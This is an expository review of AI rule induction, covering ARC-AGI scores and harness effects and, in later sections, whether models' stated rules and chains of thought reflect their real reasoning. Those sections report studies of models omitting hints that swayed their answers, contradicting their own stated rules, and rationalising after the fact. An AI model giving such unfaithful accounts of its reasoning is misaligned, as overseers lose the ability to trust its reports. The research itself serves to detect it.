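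After the search, another program shortened the fitting formulas without changing any answer on the original worlds. On the 64 hard puzzles, this cut their average size from 128 symbols to 98, but the share right on all new worlds rose only from 18.9% to 20.0%. Every formula no longer than the hidden one was right on all new worlds, compared with at most 1.7% of those more than 25 symbols longer. When two formulas for the same puzzle were both longer than the hidden one, the shorter had no reliable advantage.

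Shorter formulas generalise better, but mainly because the shortest ones are close to the hidden rule. Cutting a patchwork formula from 128 symbols to 98 doesn't stop it being a patchwork. A solver also can't directly compare its formula's length with the hidden formula's, because it doesn't know how long the hidden formula is.

A conventional solver without a language model searched a small set of templates that Batzoglou had tailored to these puzzles. On the 300 puzzles, it found a fitting formula for 59.7% and one that was right on all new worlds for 54.3%. Kimi K2.7 Code with the search fitted more puzzles (64.7%) but was right on all new worlds for fewer (39.0%). The templates work like a well-chosen prior because they exclude most patchworks, but they also exclude some hidden rules. On the 64 hard puzzles, the solver fitted only 18, compared with 57 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

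### Programs for grid puzzles

The same approach has been part of the rapid progress on ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and an annual contest, now calls the original puzzles ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o reached 5% on them in 2024. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024).

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder puzzles. In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams competed and the best system solved 24% of the private test set at 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Late that year, the company Poetiq reached 54% on the separate semi-private test set at about $31 per puzzle. The previous best on that set was 45%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at $77 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks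 another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq's system has a model write code for each puzzle, runs and checks the code, fixes errors, and combines several independent runs.

In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25% on the private set, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the contest's target of 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives Chen's score and notes that the system ran offline on hidden puzzles. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the contest's computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

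In one of the top-ranked systems, several agents (models that can run code and keep files) work separately on a puzzle, each writing and testing programs that transform the grids. A later step inspects their solutions and revises the proposed outputs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that this system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Because the last step can change an output, the submitted grid may not be one that any of the tested programs produced.

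It is hard to tell how much of the rise since 2025 came from checking programs. Frieder also compressed a 176-billion-parameter model to run on the contest's hardware, trained it further with reinforcement learning, and sped up its output. He attributes the score to many such choices rather than any one component.

A system can also solve some of these puzzles without writing a rule. The Tiny Recursive Model, which ARC Prize lists among its 2025 prizewinners, is a network with about 7 million parameters that repeatedly improves its answer. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The contest scores only the output grids, so a higher score could come from better rules or from better direct guesses.

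### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the fixed examples with turn-based games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.26%, according to *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%.

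The announcement gives the human score as 100%, which means people can solve every game. A model's score instead depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on that measure. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 60% of the games, or that it did worse than most people.

OpenAI suspected that the official harness partly caused its models' low scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two problems with the harness. After every action, it discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of the moves and some brief notes, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost its early observations.

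OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, which it calls compaction. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. The model spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

A third harness, Schema, raised the same model's score much further.

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games |
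|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

In a forum post, westurner quotes the Schema result from the system's announcement, along with a score of 99% using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The post also quotes a comparison with the history of physics. When an experiment failed to detect the medium in which light was supposed to travel, Hendrik Lorentz kept the medium and adjusted the rules, while Albert Einstein dropped the medium from the description of the world. Similarly, a player whose prediction fails can add an exception to its rule or decide that it has been tracking the wrong things.

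A simpler harness seems to work about as well. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes one that logs every move outside the model and lets the model retrieve the parts it needs. The research behind it reports scores similar to Schema's with a fraction of the text. If so, much of Schema's gain may come from giving the model a usable memory rather than from any particular method of revising theories.

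### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games under two setups. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction, as in OpenAI's experiment. These are the scores in per cent at different reasoning settings.

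| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% compare the standard harness at maximum effort with the adapter at high effort. At the same effort, the adapter added between 36 and 60 percentage points. Reasoning effort greatly affected scores with the standard harness but hardly changed them with the adapter, which would make sense if longer reasoning mostly helped the model reconstruct what it had worked out on earlier turns. The adapter also cost less, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000 for the run at maximum effort.

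In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That score also came from the adapter, and Faisal gives 70.3% for the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness at 81.2%, so which model looks best can depend on the software around it.

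### Whether the score belongs to the model

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. Results from the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, are evidence against this. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3%, while GPT-6 Astra scored over 98% with a harness that does much the same. The two scores come from different sets of games, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap. The model also made a large difference with the official harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

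A harness that adds retained reasoning and compaction gives the model no information about the game beyond what it has already seen and thought. People playing the same games remember their ideas from one move to the next, and they would probably score badly too if they forgot them after every move. It therefore seems fair to credit the model with what it does when it can remember its own work.

The model deserves less credit when a harness supplies a method. If the harness prompts the model to state a theory, test it and reconsider what it is tracking, the designers have done part of the scientific work. The Schema scores quoted above also come from the public games, which anyone can study while building a harness. A score on hidden games would be better evidence that the method works on unfamiliar rules.

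ARC Prize's argument for its standard harness, as OpenAI summarises it, is that simple software makes a model's shortcomings easier to see and comparisons fairer. That is reasonable, but the same software can suit one model better than another. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a long task, so a harness that discards it tests them under unusual conditions. The standard score helps measure how well a model performs with limited memory, while the adapter score is more useful for predicting what it can do in a product that preserves its reasoning.

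Tufa Labs, one of three winners of an early ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, found that hand-crafted tools hurt its system, according to ARC Prize. The team credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images as well as text. Its model wrote code, while the models in the other two winning systems picked actions directly. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with a score of 72.56%.

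### The rules behind the game scores

ARC Prize also reported that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic descriptions, with the game mechanics written as logical rules. The model developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. This resembles a propose-check-revise loop, except that the game provides the check each time a move has an unexpected result.

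Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A player relying on trial and error could hardly do this, so Astra probably had rules, stated or not, that were good enough to predict the effects of its moves.

That still allows unintended rules. Suppose a door opens when the player picks up a key, and the key always lies on a blue tile. A player who thinks the tile opens the door will step on it, pick up the key and finish as quickly as one who knows the real rule. The mistaken player would take extra actions only on a level where the key was somewhere else.

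The score counts actions, so it doesn't measure how often Astra's written rules matched the real mechanics. Each game is a program, so a tester could measure this by translating a model's rules into code and comparing the predicted result of each move with what the game does, including in situations the model never reached. Frieder's agents already save their confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses in files, so the tester would have plenty to check.

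## Whether a stated rule describes the model's own behaviour

GPT-6 Astra wrote down rules for the games it played. Running those rules as code would show how well they predict the games, but not whether Astra used them to choose its moves. Testing that requires comparing the stated rules with what Astra does.

Let *m*(*x*) be the model's answer to a case *x*, and *r*(*x*) the answer that its stated rule gives. Behavioural faithfulness on a set of cases is the share for which *m*(*x*) = *r*(*x*). This definition does not involve the hidden rule, so a stated rule can be perfectly faithful and still be wrong. Process faithfulness also requires the model to compute the things that the rule mentions and base *m*(*x*) on them.

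Suppose a model sorts positive whole numbers into two groups and states its rule as "divide by nine and accept the number if nothing is left over". Internally, it adds up the digits, repeats this until one digit is left, and accepts the number if that digit is 9. Both procedures accept exactly the same numbers, so the stated rule is behaviourally faithful, but it does not describe how the model reaches its answers.

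### Counting agreement

To measure behavioural faithfulness, a tester asks the model to state a rule and answer a set of cases, and has a person or program independently apply the rule to the same cases.

How well a stated rule appears to match a model's behaviour depends heavily on the test cases. Suppose a model accepts strings of words that start with "lizard" but states that it accepts any string containing "lizard". Of 100 test strings, 50 start with the word, 45 don't contain it and five have it somewhere else. The stated rule agrees with the model on 95 strings but is wrong on all five where the two rules differ.

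Mayne and colleagues found a real example of this with GPT-5.2. In a moral dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to do nothing and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. "Don't act" and "spare the women" both fit the first choice, but only "spare the women" fits the second. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair of dilemmas.

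When a model states a rule and answers in the same reply, it can follow the rule as it would follow anyone's instructions, so the agreement between them may not carry over to answers it gives without stating a rule. When o3 stated the intended rule for a ConceptARC item, its grid was right 96% of the time, but it gave the rule and the grid in one reply. Its stated rule for an item also often changed from one run to the next.

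### Models that could sort text but not explain how

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) introduced an early test of this kind, ArticulateRules, in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*. They had done most of the work by June 2023, so its scores are out of date. A model saw five-word strings, each labelled true or false by a simple rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". The test used 29 kinds of rule.

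A tester can't judge an explanation without some idea of which rule the model is following. Sherburn and colleagues therefore required a model to classify well before they asked it to explain. They also altered strings in 15 ways to distinguish the intended rule from similar ones. For a rule about the word "paris", for example, one altered string contained "parisian" instead. If a model still labelled nearly all the strings correctly, the intended rule was a good approximation of its behaviour, and the model should have been able to state it.

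Each model's scores below are averages, in per cent, over the three kinds of rule on which it classified ordinary strings best.

| Model | Labels, ordinary strings | Labels, altered strings | Picking the rule from two | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 72 |
| GPT-3 | 99 | 90 | 45 | 7 |
| Curie, a smaller GPT-3 | 94 | 76 | 44 | 1 |

GPT-3 classified nearly as well as GPT-4 but could rarely state the rule. The models may have been explaining different rules, because the best three were chosen separately for each model. GPT-4 had also been trained to follow instructions, and the GPT-3 models had not, which may explain part of the difference.

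The researchers then trained GPT-3 on ten kinds of rule. It learned to classify almost perfectly, including on the altered strings, but none of its 200 explanations was right. They trained it further on correct explanations for nine kinds of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. Its explanations still scored 0% on seven of the ten kinds, and above 15% on only one.

GPT-3 could evidently follow a rule that it could not state. The reason may be that its training covered only nine kinds of rule. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model both to follow and to state rules of the form "at least *m* of these conditions", its ability to state rules carried over to rules joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from the training. Training on hundreds of true-or-false answers may also have damaged GPT-3's ability to write anything else, as narrow training may have done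 to the model that Liu and colleagues trained only to state rules. This explanation is less likely, because GPT-3's later practice in writing explanations should have repaired much of the damage.

Sherburn and colleagues call a high score on ArticulateRules necessary but insufficient for showing that a model's stated rules are faithful. A model could score well by writing the most likely rule for the examples without using any information about its own classifications, just as a person who had never seen the model's labels could.

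### Faithful to the wrong rule

The opposite pattern, in which a model follows a wrong rule, appears in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. GPT-4 received descriptions of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", and had to work out which ones were "wudsy". The 112 hidden rules came from an earlier experiment with people. Thirty-four depended only on an object's own features ("circle and blue"), and the other 78 depended on how an object compared with the rest of its set ("same color as another object").

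Each rule had 25 sets of objects. For each new set, GPT-4 stated its current rule, then labelled the objects. The researchers turned the stated rules into Python code and ran them on the same objects. The table gives the results as percentages. For the comparison rules, the first two rows cover only a random fifth.

| Measure | Feature rules | Comparison rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels agree with its stated rule | 96.3 | 95.5 |
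| Stated rule fits the earlier labels | 90.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4's labels are correct, last quarter of the objects | 93.4 | 68.7 |
| Final stated rule gets every label right | 44.1 | 0 |

For the comparison rules, GPT-4 never ended up with the right rule, but it still labelled objects according to its wrong rules. Its rules tended to combine the features of earlier positive examples. When the right rule was "same color as another object", its final rule was "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))", which matched 39% of the known labels.

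The researchers think the simplest explanation is that the stated rule and the labels come from a common representation. A simpler one is that GPT-4 read the rule it had just written and applied it. The study has some evidence for this, because GPT-4's late labels on the feature rules were 98.7% correct when it did not have to state a rule and 93.4% correct when it did. Writing the rule down seems to have changed how it labelled the objects, so the stated rules would probably agree less well with the labels it gave without them. Running the code on those labels would be an easy way to check.

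People may be no better than models at describing the rules they use. In the original experiment, participants' descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying.

### Stating a colour threshold and breaking it

Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, tested newer models on a question with no correct answer. They coloured in between 0% and 100% of the pixels in line drawings of objects and shapes. A model had to state what share of an object must be red for it to count as red, and to name the colour of the object in the picture. If the model states a threshold of 50%, the faithful answer for an apple that is 30% red is "white".

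GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases with objects that have a usual colour. In one example, it set a threshold of 50%, noted that an apple was predominantly white, and still answered "red". When the researchers asked it to estimate the amount of colour, its estimates closely tracked the true percentages, so misjudging the amount can't be the reason.

Prior knowledge about objects seems to be the main reason the models didn't follow their own thresholds. When similar amounts of colour were visible, all five models followed their thresholds less often for objects in their usual colours than for plain shapes. The difference was 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 25 for GPT-5 and 32 for the small Qwen3.5-9B. Among 173 people who took a shorter version, the difference was about 2 points and could have been zero. Four of the five models named the usual colour for 15% to 25%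 of the objects that had no colour.

The paper also concludes that people are faithful to their stated rules, which is a generous reading. People who stated a threshold before seeing any pictures put it at 60% on average, but they switched to the colour name at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute the gap to people's known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers. However, the research they cite found overestimates of 10% to 20%, which are too small to make 33% look like 60%. The survey also didn't ask participants to estimate coverage.

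People's answers agreed more than 80% of the time with a threshold that the researchers inferred from those same answers. This shows that people were consistent, but a model that used one threshold and reported another would pass the same check. The evidence that models and people differ is much stronger for the effect of familiar objects than for faithfulness as a whole.

### Explanations that help to predict answers

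Most explanations are not precise enough for a program to apply. Mayne and colleagues got around this by using other language models as readers. A reader sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicts how the first model will answer the second one. It does this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. If *a* is the readers' accuracy without the explanation and *b* their accuracy with it, the score is

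(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

The questions asked, for example, whether a described patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The second question differed from the first in at most two features. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% scores 0.3, because it removes three tenths of the errors.

All 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave explanations that helped readers' predictions on average, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. But for 5% to 15% of the questions, all five readers predicted the wrong answer even with the explanation. The rate was about 15% for the smallest models and 6% to 8% for most of the leading ones.

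An explanation could help a reader without containing anything specific to the model that wrote it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that what models write about themselves is generic. Different models agree with many of the same statements at similar rates, so a description of a typical model will often fit any particular one. Mayne and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped readers more, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the individual model, though readers still made most of the errors they would have made without the explanations.

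*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar comparison with both people and models as readers, and treats the result as a measure of usefulness. That seems right, because an explanation can help readers predict a model's behaviour even if the model reached its answer in some other way and wrote the explanation afterwards.

### Stating rules and playing well

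In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a model states a hidden rule in one test and acts on it in another. Zheng and colleagues had another language model grade each stated rule as 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right), and its grades agreed with those of two people about as well as the two people agreed with each other. For the game itself, they multiplied the success rate by a measure of efficiency,

(*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1),

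where *t* is the number of attempts the player needed and *n* is the number that trying everything would take. If there are nine possible weapons, winning on the first attempt scores 1, on the third 0.25 and on the ninth 0.

The overall correlation between the two scores was 0.54, but it was 0.72 for tasks that required choosing the right item and only 0.36 for tasks that required working out a missing step, which is weak enough that it could be due to chance. The correlation for people was 0.85, based on only seven participants. People who missed the rule generally played inefficiently, whereas some models, especially Gemini 3.1 Flash, played fairly well on tasks where they had stated almost nothing correct about the rule.

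Copying explains part of this. Zheng and colleagues varied how many of the informative accounts a model could read. On one task, scores peaked when there were still too few accounts to determine the rule, and fell as more were added. When there are few accounts, only a few different items appear in them, so a player who picks one of those items at random has a good chance of being right. The scores followed this chance more closely than they followed the evidence for the rule. On four other tasks, scores rose until there were enough accounts to determine the rule and then levelled off, as expected if the models were inducing it.

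The grader compared each stated rule with the hidden rule, not with the model's moves, so these correlations don't measure faithfulness. A model that stated a wrong rule and played by it would be faithful but score badly on both measures. Zheng and colleagues could measure faithfulness by recording a model's first choice of weapon in each game and checking whether its stated rule gives the same weapon.

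### Rules learned in training

A model can also learn a rule during training, so that the examples are no longer in its prompt when someone asks about the rule. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its recipes. One version was trained on recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, and another was rewarded for leaving them out. Neither version was told the rule.

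| Measure, on 100 new dishes | Before training | Trained on recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes with none of the five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it listed as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Dishes for which it named a banned ingredient that a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The trained models followed the ban but almost never listed the banned ingredients when asked what they would avoid. Adding 20 examples of a correct self-description to the recipes did not help.

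The last row shows that the trained models had largely stopped writing "garlic" and "butter" in any context, even when describing what a professional chef would do. They may therefore have failed to report the ban because they had learned not to write those words, rather than because they lacked self-knowledge. A fairer test would let the model answer without naming the ingredients, for example by choosing between two numbered lists.

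Agarwal also reports that the model predicted its own behaviour well when asked which ingredients it would use. Its lists were right about 87.8% of the ingredients, compared with 77.4% for a predictor that knew only how often the model avoided each one. But writing a list of ingredients is very close to writing the recipe, so the model may have done the same task twice.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) uses a more demanding prompt. It asks the model to describe a newly learned word for a style of answer, such as flattery, in a way that would cause the behaviour if used as an instruction. A tester can then give the description to an untrained copy of the model to see whether the behaviour appears. For Agarwal's cook, a good description would make an untrained model leave out the same five ingredients.

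According to *Strangers to Themselves*, models may lack self-knowledge because their training doesn't select for accurate self-descriptions. If so, training them on their own measured behaviour might improve their self-knowledge and make their reports more useful. But a model could learn to predict its answers from past records rather than by introspection, much as people learn from others that they snore.

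### The dispute over omitted hints

Agreement between a stated rule and a model's answers can't establish process faithfulness, because the model can compose the rule after it has its answers. A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, but researchers disagree about how to tell whether that chain of thought is faithful.

The usual test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint must have influenced it. Researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If it doesn't, they call it unfaithful, because it gives an argument for B but omits the hint that changed the model's answer.

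Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. A short text can't list everything that affects a large network, so an omission doesn't make the rest of the text false. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, finding that at least 80% of the chains of thought behind switched answers didn't mention the hint. They then ran other tests on the same chains.

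When they replaced the chain with an ellipsis, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. So a chain could affect the answer even when it didn't mention the hint. They also sampled many chains for each question and estimated how often at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the estimate was close to 90% with 16 chains. It barely rose with more chains when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata or marked with black squares.

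Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that many of the omissions were cases of incompleteness. I think it is weak evidence. If each chain independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will do so 89% of the time, and a user normally reads only one. They argue that chance mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint, but different starting rates are enough to explain why the growth differed. With a 0.1% chance per chain, the probability of at least one mention in 16 chains is only 1.6%. The model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable, missing about two thirds of the mentions that people found.

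Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can act. Let *p*(question, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after a particular question and chain of thought. Then

direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original chain) − *p*(original question, original chain),

indirect effect = *p*(original question, hinted chain) − *p*(original question, original chain).

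The model wrote the "hinted chain" after seeing the hint, but the chain doesn't mention it. Suppose the probability is 10% with neither the hint nor this chain, 30% with the hint alone, and 25% with the chain alone. The hint's direct effect is then 20 points, and its indirect effect, through the chain, is 15. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every small model and set of questions, and sometimes larger than the direct effect.

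The chain of thought therefore has some effect on the answer and is not always idle commentary. But an argument for B will make B more likely even if the model wrote it only because a professor had said B. The indirect effect is what we would expect if the model writes a rationalisation and then bases its answer on it. Both sides can be right, because whether the chain affects the answer is a separate question from whether a reader can learn from it what the decisive influence was. The second question matters more to someone who wants to know which rule a model is following.

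Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention hints clearly more often than earlier models, but they caution that this does not make reasoning models highly faithful in absolute terms. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the final answer left out the hint in 55.4% of the cases where the chain of thought acknowledged it. In 11.8% of all the cases that a hint had influenced, neither the chain of thought nor the final answer mentioned it. A stated rule is part of the final answer, so a tester who can also read the chain of thought will catch some influences that the rule omits, but not all.

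### Translating a network's numbers into text

A tester can check a model's explanation against its activations, the numbers the network computes as it works. *NeuroFaith* (2025) compares the steps in an explanation with what it can decode from the activations. In one example, the model answered a two-step question wrongly and gave Sam Cooke as the intermediate step. *NeuroFaith* found no sign of Cooke in the activations, but it found Louis Armstrong, the correct intermediate step, in two middle layers. The model apparently hadn't taken the step it stated, although failing to decode something doesn't prove that it is absent.

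Other methods feed one model's activations into a second model and ask it questions about them in plain English. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, doubt that the answers reveal anything beyond the text given to the first model. They gave the second model that text instead of the activations and asked the same questions, for example about a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy from the text alone was 64%, the same as the better of two activation methods. With a Mistral model, it was 68%, compared with 61% from activations.

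They also showed that another program could often reconstruct the text from the activations well enough to answer the questions. When the two models had learned different facts, the answers tended to match what the second had learned, even though the questions were about the first.

Suppose a model reads the sequence 1, 2, 4 and a second model, given the first model's activations, reports "doubling". The second model may have recovered the three numbers and induced the rule itself, in which case its report is no evidence that the first model had formed any rule. To distinguish these cases, a tester would need examples for which the two models prefer different rules, and could then check whose rule the report matches.

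The doubt applies more to some questions than to others. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), models trained to answer questions about activations ("readers") have recovered information that another model learned in training and that was absent from the text that model was processing. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested this with models trained to keep a secret, such as a word they must not reveal. The reader did worse with activations from after the network's midpoint. Further training on a concept can also make a reader miss that same concept. For rules learned in training, like the ban on garlic, a reader could therefore add evidence by reporting the rule, but its failure to report one would be only weak evidence that the model had not learned it.

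### Representations of a rule inferred from examples

Evidence also suggests that a model forms an internal summary of the task when it reads examples. Researchers record the activations at the end of a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", reduce them to a single list of numbers, and add that list to the model's activations on a prompt without examples. If the model then starts giving opposites, the list carries information about the task. Such lists are called task vectors or function vectors, depending on how researchers extract them. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) summarises the results as showing that these vectors partly recover the effect of the examples.

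This is stronger evidence than the clustering of ConceptARC-100 puzzles by action inside a model, because here changing the activations also changes the answers. It is much less clear what the vectors represent. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If that is right, the vector may be closer to an average example than to a rule. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that transferable representations tend to appear only at certain points in the text, such as the colon just before an answer. A model may therefore not represent a single rule continuously as it processes the prompt. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) calls the existing results largely heuristic, since researchers usually define a task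 vector by how they extract it and rarely check whether a finding holds for other models.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines the abstract pattern ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. It concludes that the model already contains a circuit for this pattern and that the examples mainly strengthen its input. Copying the relevant activations into another run gave 88% accuracy, compared with 99% when the model saw ten examples. On this account, the model selects a rule it can already carry out instead of building a new one. That could help explain why models fall back on familiar kinds of rule, but ABA is a very simple pattern, and the finding may not extend to rules that combine several conditions.

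The same technique could test a stated rule. A tester would choose examples that fit two rules, ask the model which one it is using, and copy its activations into a prompt without the examples. The tester would then add new cases for which the two rules give different answers. If the model had stated "doubling" but the copied activations made it continue 1, 2, 4 with 7 rather than 8, its stated rule would not describe what it had taken from the examples.
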